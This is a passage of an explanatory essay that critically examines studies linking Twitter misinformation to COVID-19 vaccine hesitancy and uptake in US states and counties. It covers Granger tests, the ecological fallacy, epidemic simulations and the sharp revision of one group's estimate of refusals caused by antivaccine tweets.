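x(t, r) = a₁x(t−1, r) + … + aₙx(t−n, r) + b₁y(t−1, r) + … + bₙy(t−n, r) + ε′(t, r)

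The weights a and b are the same for every region. If misinformation helps to forecast hesitancy, the second model's errors will be smaller. The researchers measured the improvement, E, by summing each model's squared errors and subtracting the second total from the first. They used n = 6 days because that gave the largest improvement, and got similar results with windows two days shorter or longer.

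A positive E isn't enough to show a link in time between misinformation and hesitancy, because giving a regression more variables almost always improves its fit a little, even if the new variables are random numbers. The F-test is the usual way to account for this, but the researchers thought it unsuitable because some areas had missing days and the areas might not be independent of one another. Instead, they randomly shuffled the misinformation data 10,000 times and recalculated E each time. Shuffling removes any real link in time, so the shuffled results indicate how much improvement to expect from chance.

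The shuffled data gave a stronger result than the real data in 5.19% of trials for states (p = 0.0519), just above the conventional 5% threshold for significance, and in fewer than 0.1% of trials for counties. Increases in misinformation tended to precede increases in hesitancy by about two to six days.

Fixed differences between areas, such as their politics, can't explain why hesitancy moves a few days after misinformation does, so it is harder to attribute the association to them alone. The researchers also removed long-term trends from both series. But a common cause could still produce the result if it affected misinformation first. For example, local television might report that a healthy person died soon after vaccination. Some people tweet links about it that evening, including links to low-credibility sites. Others never see those tweets, but they talk to relatives over the next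 few days and decide to wait. Misinformation would rise before hesitancy, so the data would pass the test even though the tweets changed nobody's mind.

The paper also describes testing only whether misinformation helps to forecast hesitancy. Testing the reverse would have been useful, because if each helped to forecast the other, a common cause or a feedback loop would look more likely.

### From areas to people

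A more basic problem is that the study compares places, not people. For example, one town of 1,000 people might have five who share misinformation and 200 who are hesitant, while another of the same size has ten who share it and 300 who are hesitant. Misinformation and hesitancy rise together, but the extra 100 hesitant people might not use Twitter at all. Drawing conclusions about individuals from data like these is known as the ecological fallacy.

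Pierri and colleagues accept this and fill the gap with other research, citing a randomised experiment by Loomba and colleagues in which seeing misinformation reduced people's stated willingness to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Among those who had previously intended to get vaccinated, intent fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US. Such experiments show that misinformation can change what people say they will do, but not how often this happened in ordinary life, where people choose what to read and may scroll past most of it.

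The data also cover only what local users shared, which can differ a lot from what local people saw. A Twitter user in Ohio may follow nobody else in Ohio, and a few national accounts, such as Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, drew many of the retweets. The authors suggest that Twitter users might also spread misinformation offline to the people around them, so local sharing could influence even neighbours who never go online. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

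The timing of the uptake data is another difficulty, because the week of 19 to 25 March came more than three weeks before all US adults became eligible on 19 April. A state might have had low uptake because of its eligibility rules or a shortage of appointments. The authors reply that uptake was strongly correlated with hesitancy (−0.71), which suggests that it mostly reflected demand. This answer is reasonable but partial, because a correlation of that size leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The objection applies less to the hesitancy results, since the survey asked people what they would do if offered a vaccine that day.

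When the paper came out, co-author John Bryden said that it was "difficult to make a causal link" to actual vaccination behaviour and that the results suggested one "might be there" (Hendrix 2022, *Researchers See Clear Link Between Twitter Misinformation and COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*). The group's later paper, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, calls the 2022 finding a "temporal correlation".

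### What other teams found

Lyu, Zheng and Luo (2021), in *Misinformation versus Facts*, avoided the eligibility problem by studying the period from 19 April to 30 June 2021. They collected nearly four million tweets from users in identifiable US states and calculated the percentage of users in each state who posted links to "fake news" sites, a category that also included conspiracy theories and extremely biased news. They compared the states day by day and averaged the results, adjusting for the similarity between consecutive days. Their model also controlled for education, income, race, voting and the severity of the pandemic.

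They found no significant relationship between the percentage of fake-news users and the number of people newly vaccinated each day (p = 0.566). The coefficient was negative, as expected from the Indiana results, but its standard error was almost twice as large.

This is weak evidence against an effect because Lyu and colleagues had only 26,998 fake-news tweets, or about seven per state per day. The smallest state had 2,796 tweets of any kind over the ten weeks, so at the national rate about 19 of them would have had fake-news links. Daily percentages based on so few tweets are mostly noise, and noise in an explanatory variable tends to hide a real relationship. The study period also differs. By late April many of the keenest people had already had a first dose, so new vaccinations depended more on people who were undecided or had found it hard to get an appointment.

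Lyu and colleagues also found that states with more users who shared *fact-based* news had significantly lower vaccination rates (p < 0.001), a more troubling result for this line of research. They suggest that accurate news about vaccines may have raised concerns among hesitant people, and point out that some people in Loomba's experiment also became more negative after seeing correct information. They also found that users who shared only fact-based news had more followers than those who shared only fake news.

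That might be right, and it would fit the evidence that accurate but alarming stories did more damage than falsehoods. But the result could also come from a difference between states that the model didn't include. The same could be true when a similar model links misinformation to lower uptake.

(The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues write that a one percent increase in fact-sharing users goes with 0.87 fewer people per hundred vaccinated each day, though their table of results has 0.96. Either would be an implausibly large drop. The numbers make more sense if the variable runs from 0 to 1, so that the coefficient describes a change from no users to all of them.)

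Sharma, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives*, found a much stronger association than the Indiana group did. They collected 29.7 million vaccine tweets between 9 December 2020 and 24 April 2021. For each state, they divided the number of tweets that linked to unreliable or conspiracy sites by the number that linked to reliable ones. This ratio had a correlation of −0.731 with the percentage of the state's population vaccinated by 6 June.

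By the later date, every adult had been eligible for nearly seven weeks, so the pattern that Pierri and colleagues saw in March was evidently not just a product of early shortages and eligibility rules. But Sharma and colleagues didn't adjust for anything, and their chart shows Republican states with more misinformation and fewer vaccinations. Their ratio also falls when people share more links to reliable news, so it partly measures how many of a state's Twitter users read mainstream newspapers. The study also isn't fully independent of the Indiana one, because it used the same method to locate users and took some of its site ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It confirms that the raw association was real and lasted into the summer, but doesn't help separate the influence of misinformation from that of politics.

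## Estimating how many vaccinations antivaccine tweets prevented

A correlation between places doesn't show how many people misinformation affected, even when it passes a Granger test. Menczer's group has since used epidemic models to work out how much damage misinformation could do if it changed people's behaviour, and to estimate how many vaccinations it prevented.

### A simulation of the worst case

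In *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025) simulated a disease spreading through a population in which some people are misinformed. They used CoVaxxy tweets from January to September 2021 to record who had retweeted whom among users in the 341 US counties with more than 200 Twitter users each. Anyone who had shared a link to a site that NewsGuard scored below 60 counted as misinformed from the start.

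Other users became misinformed if they had retweeted at least φ misinformed accounts. For example, someone who had retweeted three became misinformed if φ was 3, but not if it was 4. The process ran for a single step, so newly misinformed users didn't convert others.

This definition is very loose at φ = 1. As the paper describes the network, any retweet connects two users, so someone who retweeted an accurate tweet from an account that had once linked to a listed site would count as misinformed.

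The researchers then built a network of about 20 million simulated people to match each county's 2020 vote and its share of misinformed users. They used mobile-phone data from 2019 to set how often people from different counties met. Each person had 25 contacts on average, which was normal before the pandemic.

The key setting is p, the probability of catching the disease from an infected contact in a day. DeVerna and colleagues set it to 1 for misinformed people and 0.01 for everyone else. A misinformed person with one infected contact is therefore certain to catch the disease that day. If nobody were misinformed, an infected person would infect about 0.25 others a day (25 × 0.01), or 1.25 over the five days an infection lasts, barely enough to sustain an epidemic.

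With φ at 1, the peak was six times as high as with φ at 20 and came about two weeks earlier. Over the whole epidemic, an additional 14% of the population caught the disease, a relative increase of 32%, so the totals must have been roughly 58% and 44%. DeVerna and colleagues estimate that this difference amounts to nearly 47 million more Americans infected and over $143 billion in added health care costs.

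They present these figures as a bound on the harm rather than an estimate of it. Real people who refuse masks and vaccines don't catch a virus from every infected contact, and the authors call their extreme values "somewhat arbitrary". The simulation also covers only a single wave, in which nobody becomes more careful when neighbours fall ill.

The 14% figure compares a gullible population with a resilient one. The resilient population, with φ at 20, still includes everyone who shared a low-credibility link. A country with no misinformation might do better than either, so 14% is also not a clean upper bound on the effect misinformation can have.

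More fundamentally, the simulation can't show that misinformation changes behaviour, because the researchers assumed it does when they chose the two values of p. They acknowledge this and say the field needs models that can support the assumption with evidence from outside the laboratory.

### Fitting a model to county records

In *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden ask whether US counties with more exposure to antivaccine tweets went on to vaccinate fewer people than they otherwise would have.

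The researchers first trained a classifier, a program that labels each tweet "antivaccine" or "other". The group usually relied on lists of websites, but the classifier let them also count tweets without links. A tweet counted as antivaccine if it expressed the belief that COVID-19 vaccines were bad, ineffective, not really vaccines, or harmful (without specific evidence). The training set had 4,200 hand-labelled tweets from CoVaxxy and 2,000 from an older collection about vaccines in general.

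The classifier correctly labeled 94% of 900 other tweets, but most tweets about vaccines aren't antivaccine, so a program could score well by rarely using that label. The F1 score, which combines the share of antivaccine tweets that the classifier finds with the share of its antivaccine labels that are correct, was 0.74. If both shares were 74%, the classifier would miss 26 of every 100 antivaccine tweets and wrongly label 26 others as antivaccine. Even this score may be too high, because the researchers discarded tweets on which their two annotators disagreed, and those were presumably harder to classify.

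The researchers used the classifier's count of antivaccine tweets for each county and day to estimate E, the county's exposure. Nobody recorded what people in a county read, so E depends on where the tweets came from.

The epidemic model divides each county's population into people who are susceptible (S), infected, recovered or vaccinated. It also has a variable α, the fraction of people who are unwilling to be vaccinated. Two equations connect tweets to vaccinations:

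daily change in α = (γₚ + γₑE)(1 − α)

daily vaccinations = νS(1 − α)

Here γₚ is a drift towards unwillingness that is the same across the country, γₑ is the strength of the effect of exposure, and ν is the rate at which willing people get vaccinated.

In a hypothetical county, 70,000 people are still susceptible, and 30% of them are unwilling to be vaccinated. If 1% of the willing get vaccinated each day, the county gives 490 vaccinations a day (0.01 × 70,000 × 0.7). If one day's antivaccine tweets put off one in every thousand willing people (γₑE = 0.001), then, ignoring the drift, α rises from 0.3 to 0.3007, or 49 more unwilling people. The next day the county gives about 489.5 vaccinations, a loss of roughly half a vaccination.

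To find the real values, the researchers fitted the model to official records of cases and vaccinations from 6 February to 9 August 2021. They had usable data for 1,319 counties, but their software became unstable with so many, so they used 400 counties chosen at random and data from every eighth day. Texas is missing because the CDC had no county vaccination data for it until October.

The researchers fitted the values by Bayesian sampling, which tries many combinations and favours those that reproduce the records well. They centred their starting assumption for γₑ on zero, so that a positive result would have to come from the data. The published value of γₑ is 0.18.

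From this, they estimate that antivaccine tweets led about 14,000 people to refuse vaccination (interval: 11,414 to 16,759). By comparison, about 27 million people became hesitant over the same period.

To estimate the cases and deaths resulting from vaccine refusals, the researchers combined national records with published estimates that vaccines were 93% effective against infection and 94% against death. They calculated that an unvaccinated person had a 3.87% chance of becoming a recorded case between February and August, and a 0.057% chance of dying. Multiplying those risks by 14,086 refusals gives 545 cases and 8 deaths.

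The published paper gives the figure as "at least" 545 cases, since people who refuse a vaccine can infect others and can fall ill after August. But one part of the calculation inflates the estimate, because it applies the risk for the whole six months to everyone, although a person who would otherwise have been vaccinated in June would have been unvaccinated until then anyway.

### From 750,000 to 14,000

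The group's preprint had put the number of refusals at about 750,000, more than 50 times as many. It used the same risks, so cases and deaths fell in proportion:

| | Refusals | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2024 | 750,000 | 29,000 | 430 |
| Journal version, 2026 | 14,000 | 545 | 8 |

γₑ, the strength of the tweets' effect, fell only from 0.21 to 0.18. That drop of about a seventh would lower the estimate from 750,000 to roughly 640,000, so the rest of the fall must come from how the researchers converted γₑ into a number of people.

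To estimate the number of vaccinations prevented, the preprint multiplies exposure by the average of νSγₑ(1 − α) for each county and day, then adds up the results over the population and the whole period. In the imaginary county above, the result is the half a vaccination lost on the day after the tweets.

The printed formula counts only the vaccinations lost on the first day, but the 49 people who turned against the vaccine are still against it on later days. The county loses roughly another half a vaccination each day, though the daily loss shrinks as fewer people remain to be vaccinated. After 100 days the total is about 24, or 50 times the loss on the first day.

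The preprint describes a second calculation that doesn't have this problem. The researchers reran the fitted model with exposure set to zero everywhere and compared the outcome with the real records. The difference was 980,000 vaccinations. They considered this comparable to 750,000 and treated the agreement as a check on their method.

But a formula that counts only one day's losses should have given a far smaller number than the simulation. Roughly 160 million Americans were vaccinated during those months. The printed formula would yield 750,000 only if tweets deterred about 0.5% of willing people every day, which adds up to about 60% of them by August. An effect that large would have prevented many times more than 980,000 vaccinations.

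A result of 14,000 fits the printed formula much better. It implies that tweets deterred about 0.009% of willing people a day, or 1.7% over the period, which is several million people. Many of them would not have been vaccinated by August anyway. Multiplying 14,000 by 50, as in the imaginary county, gives 700,000, and the multiplier would be higher if vaccination were slower. So the preprint's two totals are about what you would expect if the losses accumulated.

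Most likely, the published figure applies the formula correctly but the formula measures the wrong thing. If so, 14,000 is the sum of next-day losses, and the model still implies a total somewhere in the high hundreds of thousands. This is an inference from the preprint's equations, and another change to the calculation could have produced a gap of the same size. The journal abstract gives the new figure without mentioning the old one.

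Until the authors explain why the two numbers differ, it seems unwise to quote one without the other. The published interval of 11,414 to 16,759 is far too narrow to reflect any uncertainty about which calculation to use.

### Whether the tweets were the cause

Either figure could also be wrong if something other than tweets caused the refusals, though the model accounts for several obvious alternatives. Each county has its own starting level of unwillingness, so the model doesn't attribute hostility to vaccines that already existed in February to tweets. The drift γₚ captures nationwide changes in mood. The infection rate can change every three weeks and the vaccination rate every six, to allow for new variants and the growing supply of vaccine.

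The researchers also considered reverse causation, since hesitant people may seek out antivaccine tweets. They drew a diagram of which variables influence which, including an arrow from unwillingness to exposure, and used a set of rules called do-calculus to work out that they had to hold the previous day's α constant. Finally, they shuffled exposure between counties, and the effect vanished. This shows that the effect depends on which county had which tweets, so it isn't just a by-product of national trends.

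Like the Granger test, these checks don't rule out a local trend that raised both tweets and refusals. If a county's largest employer announced in May that its staff must be vaccinated, some residents might post antivaccine tweets while others, who never use Twitter, became more determined to refuse. The model would attribute the fall in vaccinations to the tweets, because γₚ is the same everywhere and only exposure can make unwillingness grow faster in one county than in another.

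Shuffling can't detect this, because giving the county another county's tweets removes the match between tweets and refusals whether the tweets caused the refusals or the employer caused both. The diagram doesn't help either, since do-calculus gives the right adjustment only if the diagram is complete, and this one omits local news and politics.

A related weakness is that the researchers inferred α from the vaccination records instead of measuring it. The rate ν is also national, so if willing residents of a rural county with few pharmacies struggled to get appointments, the model would tend to count them as unwilling. Part of this error would go into the county's starting level. But if access got worse relative to other places during the spring, and the county also had many antivaccine tweets, some of the shortfall could be included in γₑ.

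The paper still improves on the group's 2022 regressions. It uses actual vaccinations over six months instead of one week in March, and it follows each county over time. Its abstract describes the result as "observational evidence of a causal relationship", which is fair as long as the reader keeps in mind that observational evidence for causation is weaker than experimental evidence.

### Evidence from other studies

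Experiments avoid the problem of local trends because they randomly assign who sees the misinformation. In the trial by Loomba and colleagues, misinformation lowered intent to get vaccinated by about six percentage points relative to factual information, with intervals from about 4 to 9 points in both countries. Scientific-sounding misinformation was more strongly associated with the decline. These are large effects, but the trial took place in September 2020, before a vaccine was available.

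Heidi Larson, one of its authors, said the trial "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment", according to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. DeVerna and colleagues cite another experiment, by Porter, Velez and Wood, that found no evidence that misinformation reduced people's intent to be vaccinated, though it was too small to detect a modest effect.

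Evidence about actual vaccinations is scarcer. One randomised test used online advertisements to encourage vaccination, rather than discourage it, in 1,014 US counties. The advertisements raised vaccinations by an estimated 103 per county, or about 104,000 in all, though the overall result was only significant at the 10% level. This makes it plausible that online content can change vaccination rates, with an effect that is small in each county but large in total, but it doesn't show that antivaccine tweets do so.

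*The infodemic–pandemic nexus* (2025) compares countries instead of counties. After adjusting for time trends and differences between countries, it finds that greater public engagement with unreliable online content predicts later increases in infection rates. That is consistent with the Indiana results, but infections can rise for many reasons besides refused vaccines, and the objection about local trends also applies to countries.

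A Canadian expert panel's estimates were much larger than 545 cases and 8 deaths, even though Canada has about a ninth of the population of the United States. DeVerna and colleagues report that the panel used a model to attribute at least 198,000 cases and 2,800 deaths in Canada between March and November 2021 to misinformation. Both results could be right, because the panel considered misinformation from every source, while Bollenbacher and colleagues estimate the effect of a single platform.

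The effect of a single platform may be modest. DeVerna and colleagues accept that exposure to misinformation is probably concentrated in part of the network, citing *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 *Nature* article by Ceren Budak and others. If most antivaccine tweets reach people who already agree with them, a large number of tweets may change few minds. The model cannot represent this because it assigns everyone in a county the same exposure.

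The model could also be missing the unflagged stories that Allen, Watts and Rand found so influential on Facebook, which would be a bigger omission. The classifier would catch some such content, since it detects hostility to vaccines and doesn't need a fact-checker's verdict. But a tweet that only shared the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died would probably count as "other", because it expresses no belief about vaccines.
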